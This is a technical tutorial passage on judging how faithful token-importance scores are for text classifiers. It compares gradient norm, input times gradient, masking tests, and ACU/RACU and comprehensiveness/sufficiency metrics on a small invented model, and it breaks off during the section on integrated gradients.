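# Comparing token-importance scores by faithfulness: gradient, occlusion and search methods, signed and absolute

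## What a token-importance score claims

A token-importance score measures how much one token (a word or piece of a word) mattered to a language model's prediction. Researchers compute a score for every token in the input and usually show them as a heat map, a copy of the text in which darker shading marks higher scores. They also call these scores importance measures, attributions or saliency.

People use token-importance scores to find out why a model produced an output. A developer may want to find the cause of an error, and a clinician may want to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. The law sometimes requires reasons. A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must state its "principal reasons", and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a proposal by researchers at the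 bank Wells Fargo to pick those reasons using importance scores for the items in an application.

The many methods for computing the scores often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The choice of method therefore partly determines which tokens appear important, so anyone choosing one needs a way to judge which to trust.

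### From text to a class score

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive review" or "negative review". Software first splits the text into T tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of V entries. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a 1 at that token's position in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. The T vectors form the rows of the input x, a table with T rows and V columns. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024), the main published comparison of gradient, masking and search scores, uses this notation.

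A one-hot vector identifies a token but carries no information about its meaning, so the model first replaces it with an embedding, a shorter list of d numbers learned during training. The embeddings are the rows of a table E with V rows and d columns, and multiplying the one-hot vector x<sub>i</sub> by E selects the token's row, e<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub>E. A score can measure how the output responds to a change in x<sub>i</sub> or to a change in e<sub>i</sub>. Madsen and colleagues work with the one-hot vectors, while *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) works with the embeddings, so two papers can use the same name for slightly different scores.

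The model computes a logit for each class, which can take any value. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. An explanation concerns one class y, normally the class that the model predicted, and f(x)<sub>y</sub> is the model's number for that class, or f(x) when the class is clear. Some explanations use the logit for this number and others use the probability.

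Whichever class the analyst chooses has to stay fixed while the input changes. Suppose that masking two words (replacing them with a placeholder that the model cannot use) turns a positive verdict into a negative one. The relevant output is still the one for "positive", which has fallen. An analyst who switched to the output for "negative" could see a high number before and after, and wrongly conclude that the masking had little effect.

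The aim is then easy to state: given the model, the text and the class, produce T numbers, one for each token.

### A small model with a known formula

An invented model shows where the methods part ways. Nobody trained it, and its only purpose is to separate them. The text has four tokens, "great superb slow film", and the class is "positive review". The class score is

f = 3(a + b − ab) + 0.5d − 2c

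where a, b, c and d stand for "great", "superb", "slow" and "film" in that order. Each equals 1 if its word is present and 0 if its word is masked. A score above zero favours "positive" and a score below zero favours "negative". The full text scores 3(1 + 1 − 1) + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the fully masked text scores 0.

The bracket equals 1 when at least one of "great" and "superb" is present, and 0 when both are masked. The sixteen ways of masking the text therefore produce only eight different scores.

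| "great" or "superb" present | "slow" present | "film" present | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1.5 |
| yes | yes | no | 1.0 |
| yes | no | yes | 3.5 |
| yes | no | no | 3.0 |
| no | yes | yes | −1.5 |
| no | yes | no | −2.0 |
| no | no | yes | 0.5 |
| no | no | no | 0 |

"Great" and "superb" are redundant. Masking either one leaves the score at 1.5, but masking both lowers it to −1.5, which reverses the prediction. Zhou and Shah give a natural example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", in which no single adjective is needed. "Slow" counts against the class, so masking it raises the score from 1.5 to 3.5. Their example of such a word is "cursory", in a sentence that calls a film innovative although slightly cursory. "Film" matters little, since masking it changes the score by only half a point.

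The model simplifies masking by assuming that a masked word contributes nothing. A real classifier receives a special token in place of the word, with its own one-hot vector and embedding, and may respond to that token in ways unrelated to the missing word. The formula also accepts fractions such as a = 0.5, which some gradient methods need but which correspond to no possible text.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

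The usual standard for an explanation comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other.

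A second invented model, f = 1.5d, illustrates the gap. Like the first model, it gives the full text 1.5 and the fully masked text 0, but it uses only the word "film". A heat map that highlights "great" and "superb" would look sensible for either model, but it would be wrong for the second. The faithful heat map for the second model, with "film" dark and the rest blank, would look like a mistake to most readers.

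Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction. A more plausible explanation gives the judge less reason to doubt this.

They conclude from this that human opinion about the quality of an explanation should play no part in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Labels that people supply have the same defect, since they record what a person would have relied on. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Their example is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation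 when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking heat maps go with the correct answers, but every heat map is false by design.

Some direct evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness are largely unrelated in practice. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared them in three language models on a dataset of sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that justify the answer. They measured plausibility by the overlap between the highest-scoring words and the marked words, and faithfulness by the share of random word sets that the highest-scoring words beat at preserving the model's prediction. The correlation between the two was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the study had a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a weaker link remains possible. These results don't imply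 that odd-looking explanations are the accurate ones. *ICE* also examined four sentiment examples where gradient scores had picked the word "a" over adjectives such as "gorgeous", and found that the chosen words beat none of the random sets.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider searching for such counter-examples unproductive and ask for graded measures, which are also needed to compare scores. These measures could show that a method is faithful enough for one model, task or group of inputs but not for another.

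### Why every test rests on a stand-in

Zhou and Shah call the evaluation of explanations "fundamentally ill-posed" because there is no right answer to compare a score with. People want an explanation precisely because they do not know how the model reasons. Even when every weight in the model can be inspected, the weights alone do not show which words mattered.

Researchers can build a task in which they know which tokens matter, for instance by planting an artificial clue in the training text, and then check whether a score finds them. Madsen and colleagues accept that such tests are valid for the models trained on those tasks. But they object that earlier studies found faithfulness to vary with both model and task, so a good result on a planted clue may not carry over to the model that somebody wants to explain. For ordinary models and data, researchers instead measure something that should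 correlate with faithfulness. The most common method is the masking test, which checks whether masking the supposedly important tokens hurts the model's performance more than masking random ones.

Even when a model's reasoning is fully visible, as in the invented model, there may be no single correct set of importance scores. The invented model has no single correct set of four numbers because the contribution of "great" depends on "superb": "great" adds 3 points if "superb" is masked and nothing if it is present. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, an assumption behind the use of heat maps that different parts of the input contribute independently. The invented model was designed to violate this assumption. If fixed contributions had to add up to the score under every masking, "great" and "superb" would each need 3 points, making 6 when both are present, but the model gives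 only 3.

Shanklin and colleagues describe faithfulness as an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a set of highlighted words can have more than one meaning. It may mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to support it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests based on these two readings can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

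The invented model is enough to produce such a reversal. Let one explanation name "great" and "superb", and let another name "great" and "film".

| Words named | f with those words masked | f with only those words kept |
|---|---|---|
| "great", "superb" | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| "great", "film" | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The first explanation does better on a test of dependence, which masks the named words and measures how far the score falls from 1.5. The second does better on a test of support, which keeps only the named words and measures how high the score remains. Both tests work as intended, but they check different claims, so an evaluator has to decide which claim matters for the use at hand.

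Smaller choices in test design also affect the result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses versions of both tests that record only whether the predicted class changes. The test of dependence still ranks "great" and "superb" higher, since masking them reverses the verdict, but the test of support now produces a tie because both pairs of words leave the verdict positive.

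*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), written at the company Guide Labs, tries to make the standard checkable by setting two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when somebody intervenes on the model, for example by masking a token. The second, validity, requires the intervention to be of a kind that occurred in the model's training, since the model's response to an unfamiliar input may be an artefact. The second condition is an improvement because a score can otherwise pass or fail a masking test for reasons that have little to do with the score. The evaluator still chooses the interventions and the tolerance, so the definition reduces the openness that Shanklin and colleagues describe but does not remove it.

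### Three families and two sign conventions

Gradient methods estimate a token's importance from the rate at which f changes when the input changes very slightly. Masking methods hide a token and record how much f changes. Search methods try many masking orders and rank the tokens by the order that lowers f most. Madsen and colleagues count search as a kind of masking, which is reasonable because each step of the search masks one more token. The separate label is useful because a search finds an order for the whole text, while simple masking measures each token alone.

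Scores in any of the families can be signed or absolute. A signed score separates tokens that support the explained class from tokens that count against it, while an absolute score gives only the size of a token's influence. In the invented model, a signed score can place "slow" at the opposite end of the scale from "great" and "superb". An absolute score can place "slow" at the top, because masking it always moves f by 2 points, whatever else is masked. Both descriptions are true of the model, but masking "slow" raises f, so a test that gives credit only for falls in f will rate the signed score higher.

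## Setting up the masking test

The masking test checks whether masking a score's top tokens hurts the model more than masking the same number at random. Samek, Binder and colleagues developed it for image classifiers in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They ranked small square regions of a picture by a heat map, then replaced the pixels with random values region by region, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the class score after every step. If the heat map is good, the class score should fall steeply at the start.

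Samek and colleagues also ran the procedure with the regions in random order. Almost any classifier gets worse as its input disappears, so a falling class score is evidence for a heat map only if it falls faster than it does with random order. On one of their three image datasets, gradient-based heat maps did worse than random order.

The version for text works the same way. A masking curve plots the model's performance against the share of tokens masked, most important first, and a second curve plots performance when tokens are masked in random order. Madsen and colleagues count a score as faithful only if its curve lies below the random-order curve, and the further below, the more faithful the score.

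### What the test assumes

The test assumes that masking removes a token's information and has no other effect. Samek and colleagues wanted an image region to count as relevant only if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowered the class score, so they drew the new pixels at random and repeated the process ten times. Tests on text usually insert the same placeholder every time, so the model may be reacting to the placeholder itself. Some researchers train models on masked text first for this reason. Masking does preserve the length of the text, which a model can use as a clue and which no token's score accounts for. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore chose masking over deletion in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, while Zhou and Shah delete the words.

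The test also equates importance with support for the class, so a score loses credit for ranking "slow" highly in the invented model.

Finally, the test can compare rankings only if masking all the ranked tokens lowers the model's performance. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers who test importance scores on SNLI usually mask only the first sentence. Madsen, Meade and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model often used for classification, and trained it again on the masked texts. It scored 91% with both sentences visible and 71% with the first one completely masked, because the second sentence alone often reveals the answer. Always choosing the most common class would have scored 34%. No ranking of the first sentence's tokens could therefore lower the model's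 score by much more than 20 points.

### The procedure

Madsen and colleagues mask each text in steps of 10%:

1. Record the model's performance on the unmasked text.
2. Compute a score for every token.
3. Mask the highest-scoring 10% of the tokens.
4. Record the performance on the masked text.
5. Compute the scores again on the masked text, keep the existing masks, and mask another 10% of the original number of tokens.
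6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until every token is masked.

Running the same steps with random scores gives the random-order curve. Madsen and colleagues do this for every text in a test set and for five copies of the model, each fine-tuned (trained further on the task) from a different random starting point. They report the average with a 95% confidence interval, which shows whether a gap between two curves is larger than the variation between copies.

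The text in the invented example has only four tokens, so 10% of it is less than one token. The example therefore masks one token, or 25% of the text, per step.

### Why redundant tokens call for re-scoring

Step 5 takes a lot of compute, and the older versions of the test omit it. Samek and colleagues rank the regions once and follow that order to the end. A fixed order causes problems when two tokens carry the same information.

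Madsen, Meade and colleagues illustrate this with the text "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a score ranks "great" first and "movie" second, masking both leaves "I really liked it", which is enough to recognise a positive review, so performance stays high. The score may still have been accurate, since "liked" may have become important only after "great" was masked.

Suppose that, for the invented model, a method gives "great" the full 3 points that "great" and "superb" provide together, "film" 0.5, "superb" 0 and "slow" −2. These scores add up to 1.5, the model's output for the full text, and they are a reasonable description of a model in which "superb" adds nothing once "great" is present. Masking in the fixed order of these scores removes "great" and then "film", which leaves f at 1.0. With re-scoring, the method scores the remaining words again after "great" is masked. The formula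 is then f = 3b + 0.5d − 2c, so "superb" is worth 3 points, and masking it next lowers f to −1.5.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues tested re-scoring on an artificial task with sixteen inputs, of which four were informative and mutually redundant. They ranked the inputs by the weights of a simple linear model. The resulting curve exactly matched the curve for the correct order with re-scoring, and was worse without it. They found the same problem in a set of long hospital records labelled for diabetes, where two simple gradient scores beat random order only with re-scoring. Both experiments used a variant of the test that trains a new model at every masking level. Redundancy is especially troublesome in this variant because the new model can learn to rely on whatever inputs remain.

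Re-scoring also makes a negative result easier to interpret. Under a fixed order, a score that fails to beat random order may be unfaithful, or it may have ranked a duplicate token low because the duplicate was unimportant when the tokens were scored. Re-scoring largely removes the second explanation, although a duplicate can still stay unmasked for a while if each step masks many tokens.

Re-scoring also changes what the test measures. A user normally sees one heat map, computed on the full text. The test with re-scoring evaluates the method on a series of increasingly masked texts, and the user never sees most of those heat maps. A good result is therefore evidence for the method, but only indirectly for the heat map the user sees. Testing that one ranking by itself requires the fixed order, despite its weakness with duplicates.

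### ACU and RACU

Two curves are hard to compare across many scores and datasets, so Madsen, Meade and colleagues reduce them to one number. Let r<sub>i</sub> be the share of tokens masked after step i, p<sub>i</sub> the performance under the score's order, and b<sub>i</sub> the performance under random order, with I steps in all. ACU is the area between the two curves:

ACU = Σ ½ (r<sub>i+1</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>) [(b<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) + (b<sub>i+1</sub> − p<sub>i+1</sub>)], summed from i = 0 to I − 1

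Each term is the width of a step times the average gap between the curves over that step. The area is positive where the score's curve lies below the random-order curve and negative where it lies above.

RACU divides ACU by the area between the random-order curve and b<sub>I</sub>, the performance with everything masked:

RACU = ACU / Σ ½ (r<sub>i+1</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>) [(b<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>I</sub>) + (b<sub>i+1</sub> − b<sub>I</sub>)], with the same limits

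The denominator represents an ideal absolute score, which would immediately lower performance to its fully masked level. When full masking barely lowers performance, the denominator is close to zero and RACU becomes unstable.

The worked example uses f as the performance. The random-order curve averages f over all ways of masking a given number of tokens. Masking one token gives 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 or 1.0, depending on the token, for an average of 1.875. The curve rises at first because masking "slow" gives 3.5. The order under test, picked by hand, is "film", "great", "superb", "slow".

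| Tokens masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f in random order | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0 |
| f in the hand-picked order | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 3.125 | 0 |

The gaps at both ends are always zero, so ACU is the step width times the sum of the gaps: 0.25 × 4.75 = 1.1875. The denominator of RACU is 0.25 × (0.75 + 1.875 + 1.75 + 1.125) = 1.375, where 0.75 is half the starting value. RACU is 1.1875 / 1.375, or 86%.

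Most of the area comes from a single point, the fall to −2 after the third mask. A hypothetical order that brought f to 0 with its first mask and kept it there would have gaps of 1.875, 1.75 and 1.125. These also add up to 4.75, so its ACU and RACU would be the same. A user who needs the top one or two tokens to be right would much prefer the hypothetical order, but only the curves show the difference. Madsen, Meade and colleagues noticed in their curves that the largest drop usually came within the first 10% or 20% of tokens, and that the rankings became noisy after that.

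The imaginary order behaves as an ideal absolute score should, but it gets 86% instead of 100% because the formula's denominator treats performance as already at its lowest before any masking. The shortfall shrinks as the steps get smaller. A signed score can exceed 100% by pushing the output below its fully masked level.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A second pair of measures comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that justify each answer. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those tokens are kept. A faithful score should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

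Both measures depend on how many tokens count as "highest-scoring". DeYoung and colleagues first set the cut-off to the average length of the passages that people had marked in each dataset. They then offered a version that averages over several cut-offs. Zhou and Shah take this to its limit and use every possible number of tokens. For a text of T tokens their formulas are

comprehensiveness = 1/(T + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top k tokens)]

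sufficiency = 1/(T + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(only the top k tokens of x)]

with both sums running from k = 0 to T.

The falls for the hand-picked order are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 1.5, so its comprehensiveness is 6 / 5 = 1.2. For sufficiency, the words return one at a time in the same order. The outputs are 0, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 1.5, so the gaps are 1.5, 1.0, −2, −2 and 0, and their average is −0.3. The average is negative because "slow" returned last, so the partial texts scored higher on average than the full text. The hand-picked order does better on both measures than random order, which gives 0.25 on each.

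If comprehensiveness and ACU use the same output, the same fixed order and steps of one token, ACU equals (T + 1)/T times the amount by which the score's comprehensiveness exceeds that of random order. In the example, this gives 5/4 × (1.2 − 0.25) = 1.1875. Under these conditions, the two measures rank orders for the same text identically. The real differences between the published tests are in re-scoring, the output measured and the steps.

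A ranking scores well on sufficiency if it quickly gathers enough evidence for the class, so it needs only one of two redundant words near the top, whereas comprehensiveness favours a ranking that puts both there. Shanklin and colleagues analysed this conflict between support and dependence, and it occurs in real results. DeYoung and colleagues tested a film-review classifier with gradient scores and with attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that set how much each token contributes to its summary of the text.

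| Score | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Gradient scores perform best on the first measure and attention weights on the second, though the margins are small. If a paper reports only one measure, the top-ranked method depends on which one it chose.

### Choices that change the result

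**Step size.** Larger steps require less computation, and a fixed percentage lets researchers average over texts of different lengths. But 10% is two tokens in a 20-token sentence and about 51 in a 512-token hospital record, and the method cannot adjust for redundancy among tokens masked in the same step. Madsen, Meade and colleagues compared 10% steps with single-token steps on bAbI-3, an artificial question-answering dataset. With one gradient score, masking about 30 tokens at once reduced RoBERTa's performance to 65%, while masking ten tokens one at a time, with re-scoring in between, reduced it to 30%. Their broad conclusions held for both step sizes, although they tested single-token steps only for the first ten tokens.

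Changing the step size changes the curves, and so can change the area between them. They describe this area as invariant to step size, but that holds only for the formula, which accepts steps of any width. If the worked example masks two tokens per step, the hand-picked order gives 1.5, 1.0 and 0, and the measurements miss the fall to −2 between steps. ACU drops from 1.1875 to 0.375 and RACU from 86% to 30%, for the same order on the same model.

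Comprehensiveness varies in the same way. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, which gives most of the weight to the top-ranked tokens. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) leaves out the 1% level. The divisor also differs between papers. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) divides by T instead of T + 1, which would change the example's 1.2 to 1.5. Values from two papers are comparable only if all these details match.

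**Accuracy or class probability.** Madsen and colleagues (2024) use each dataset's usual measure, often accuracy. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes only when the predicted class changes. Masking "film" lowers f from 1.5 to 1.0, which leaves the prediction positive, so accuracy would not change. The class probability does reflect such changes, but it gives confident predictions more influence on the average, because a text classified with probability 0.6 can lose at most 0.6, while one classified with near certainty can lose almost 1.

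**One text or a whole dataset.** The test works on a single text, which is what someone investigating one decision needs. Accuracy is of little use there because it can only be 0 or 1. The example averages the random-order curve over all 24 possible orders of its four tokens. A longer text has far too many orders for that, and a single random order could happen to be very good or very bad. DeYoung and colleagues average over ten random runs. Showing that one method is better than another in general requires a whole dataset, and the average may then hide a group of texts on which the better method fails.

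**Correct or predicted label.** Samek and colleagues explain the class that the model predicted and follow the output for that class, which requires no labels. Madsen, Meade and colleagues explain the correct class, often called the gold label, because they measure performance against the correct answers. If the score instead explains a wrong prediction, masking the most important tokens may correct the error, and a faithful score would appear to fail. Either choice works as long as the test measures the same class that the score explains. RoBERTa's predicted label differs from the correct one for 6% of texts in SST2, a set of film-review sentences, and for a quarter of those in RTE, a small set of sentence pairs.

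Using the gold label to choose which tokens to mask can leak that label. Madsen, Meade and colleagues imagine a dataset in which "and" is weak evidence for a positive review. Masking by importance score might remove "and" from the positive reviews but leave it in the negative ones, so a visible "and" would identify a negative review perfectly. A new model trained on the masked texts can learn this clue, and its performance may rise as more tokens are masked. The 2024 procedure keeps the same model throughout, so the model cannot learn the clue.

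None of these measures can be safely used to compare explanations of different models. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four inputs, whose true contributions are known. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Ranking the inputs by their true contributions gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, although both explanations are perfect. The second model relies mostly on one input, so its output falls sooner as inputs are removed.

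Dividing by the random-order area does not solve the problem. Both models have the same random-order curve, a straight line from 1 to 0, yet the same perfect rankings give a RACU of 25% for the first and 55% for the second. Edin and colleagues also found large differences between trained language models. On one dataset, the highest attainable comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each result between the values for the worst and best possible orders, and list eleven published studies that compared models without any such correction.

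## Computing gradient scores

The three main gradient scores for text are the gradient norm, input times gradient, and integrated gradients. They all use the same kind of derivatives but turn them into one number per token in different ways, and their results differ even on the invented model.

### The table of derivatives

The derivative of f with respect to one entry of the input x is the change in f per unit of change in that entry, for a very small change with all other entries fixed. The gradient is the table of these derivatives, with T rows and V columns like x. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole table with one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, however long the text is.

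In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient to explain single predictions. They applied it to classifiers of flowers, handwritten digits and chemical compounds. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the predicted probability, and its size shows by how much.

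In the invented model, a can be read as the total of the "great" column of x, and b, c and d as the totals of the "superb", "slow" and "film" columns. The derivatives of f = 3(a + b − ab) + 0.5d − 2c are then

- 3(1 − b) for "great"
- 3(1 − a) for "superb"
- −2 for "slow"
- 0.5 for "film"

In the full text a and b both equal 1, so the first two derivatives are 0. Because the model ignores word order, adding a little of a word has the same effect at any position, so every row of the table is the same.

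| Position | "great" column | "superb" column | "slow" column | "film" column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, holds "great" | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 2, holds "superb" | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 3, holds "slow" | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 4, holds "film" | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |

The placeholder used for masking has a column too, which contains only zeros because a masked word contributes nothing.

The table also depends on whether f is a logit or a probability. Suppose we convert the invented model's score to a probability with the usual two-class formula, p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−f</sup>). Then p = 0.82 for the full text, and each derivative of p is p(1 − p) = 0.15 times the corresponding derivative of f. The tokens stay in the same order, but all the numbers shrink, and they approach zero as the model becomes certain. With more than two classes, the order can also change, because the probability of one class depends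 on the logits of the others too. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw class score for a related reason. When they searched for an image that a classifier would assign to a given class, they found that the probability could rise just because the scores of other classes fell.

### The gradient norm

A heat map needs T numbers, so each row of V derivatives has to become a single number. The gradient norm uses the size of the row, which is usually one of two quantities:

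L1 norm of row i = Σ<sub>v</sub> |∂f/∂x<sub>i,v</sub>|

L2 norm of row i = √( Σ<sub>v</sub> (∂f/∂x<sub>i,v</sub>)² )

Both discard the signs of the derivatives, so the gradient norm exists only as an absolute score.

The method came to text from image classification. Simonyan and colleagues ranked the pixels of a photograph by the size of their derivatives, reasoning that those with the largest need the smallest change to affect the class score. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest in absolute value. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the idea to word embeddings. For sentiment classifiers, they showed the absolute values of all 60 derivatives for each word, without combining them. In a second experiment, they averaged each word's 1,000 absolute values, which ranks words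 in the same order as the L1 norm.

The choice of norm can change the ranking. A row with entries 3, 0, 0 and 0 has an L1 norm of 3 and an L2 norm of 3, while a row with entries 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2. Compared with the L1 norm, the L2 norm favors a few large derivatives over many small ones. Madsen and colleagues, who tested both norms in their 2024 comparison, remark that papers rarely discuss this step.

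For the invented model, both norms give a four-way tie, because each row has an L1 norm of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and an L2 norm of √(4 + 0.25) ≈ 2.06. With ties broken at random, the gradient norm would do no better than chance in this model's masking test.

The tie arises because the norm at a position combines the derivative for the word there with the derivatives for every other word in the vocabulary. The position of "film" has a large norm mainly because of the −2 in the "slow" column, which describes how the output would change if a little of "slow" were added there. The norm therefore measures how sensitive the output is to any change at a position. With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 words, only one of the 50,000 derivatives is for the word now at that position.

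Exact ties are unusual because most language models use word order and context, so the rows differ. But a classifier that averages its word embeddings would produce a tie for every text.

### Input times gradient

Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the corresponding entry of the input. Because the rows of x are one-hot vectors, this leaves only one derivative per row, the one for the token that is present:

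score of token i = Σ<sub>v</sub> x<sub>i,v</sub> × ∂f/∂x<sub>i,v</sub> = ∂f/∂x<sub>i,t</sub>, where t is the token at position i

Only one number remains for each token, so no norm is needed. Researchers often take its absolute value, but Madsen and colleagues point out that for text one can also keep the sign. In the invented model, the remaining entries lie on the diagonal of the table, so the scores are 0 for "great", 0 for "superb", −2 for "slow" and 0.5 for "film".

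The method also came from work on images. Madsen and colleagues cite *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016), which analysed the product on pictures of handwritten digits. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) instead credits 2016 work by Shrikumar and others, which proposed the method to sharpen heat maps. Kindermans and colleagues note that part of this sharpness comes from the input itself. Black pixels have the value 0, so their scores are 0 whatever their derivatives are. The entries for absent words in one-hot vectors are also 0, so those words score 0 too, which is useful if the aim is to explain the words that are present.

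Kindermans and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the product. They consider networks whose only nonlinear operations are ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0) and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several numbers). They prove that in these networks the product matches a known method that divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network. The shares add up to the output if we count the network's constant terms as inputs. The proof does not cover language models such as RoBERTa, which also multiply signals together.

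### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient norm and input times gradient are answers to different questions. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a model that predicts the value of two investments after ten years:

C = 1.05x<sub>1</sub> + 10x<sub>2</sub>

An investor deciding where to put another dollar should compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. Suppose the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which the first contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution reverses the order because the first is so much larger.

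Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of score local and the second kind global. Local scores describe how the output responds to tiny changes around the actual input, which someone needs to know to alter a prediction with as little editing as possible. Global scores describe the effect of a feature's presence, compared with a reference in which it is missing. Ancona and colleagues argue that an explanation should normally provide global information.

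For text, the gradient norm measures the model's sensitivity to changes at a position, while input times gradient estimates the contribution of the token at that position. The estimate assumes that f would keep changing at its current rate as the token's input value fell from 1 to 0, which is true for a linear model. Ancona and colleagues found that input times gradient, integrated gradients and single-feature masking gave equivalent results for a very shallow classifier of film reviews, which treated each word almost independently. The methods give different results for deeper models.

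### Saturation

Input times gradient gives "great" and "superb" scores of 0, even though only these words make the output positive. The four scores add up to −1.5, while f is 1.5. This problem is called saturation. The output has levelled off at the actual input, so its derivatives are zero or small even for inputs it depends on.

Baehrens and colleagues already noted that their explanation becomes a vector of zeros where the predicted probability is completely flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

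f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so input times gradient gives the only input a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a basic defect. They require an input to receive a non-zero score if changing that input alone from its reference value to its actual value changes the output.

The zeros in the invented model have a different cause. Masking only "great" leaves f at 1.5, so 0 is the correct effect of removing that word. The method fails only for the pair, because the two words together add 3 points but each receives 0. Saturation can therefore occur when a single input has passed the level where it matters, or when several inputs can replace one another.

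Li and colleagues found a similar failure in a trained model. They computed absolute derivatives for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", which a simple recurrent network correctly classified as very negative. In the heat map, the second clause had high scores and "I hate the movie" had very low ones. Yet the network confidently classified the second clause alone as positive, so the negative classification must have come from the first clause. They concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear models.

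Saturation also affects the masking test. With signed scores, input times gradient places "film" first, then "great" and "superb" in either order, then "slow". This is the hand-picked order from the earlier example, which had a RACU of 86%. Re-scoring does not help because "great" and "superb" still score 0 after "film" is masked. With an order that begins with "great" and "superb", f starts at 1.5, stays there after the first mask, then goes to −1.5, −2 and 0, which gives a RACU of 123%.

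### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by averaging derivatives over a range of inputs. The method needs a reference input x′, which represents the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, with α going from 0 to 1, and averages the derivatives along the way:

IG<sub>i,v</sub> = (x<sub>i,v</sub> − x′<sub>i,v</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x<sub>i,v</sub> dα

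The score of token i is the sum of row i. If the reference is a table of zeros, the factor multiplying the average derivative is x<sub>i,v</sub>, so only one entry per row can be nonzero, as with input times gradient. The only remaining difference is that input times gradient uses the derivative at the end of the path instead of the average along it.

In the invented model, every word is present to degree α at each point on the path from a table of zeros. The derivatives for "great" and "superb" are both 3(1 − α).

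| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative for "great" and for "superb" | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Derivative for "slow" | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
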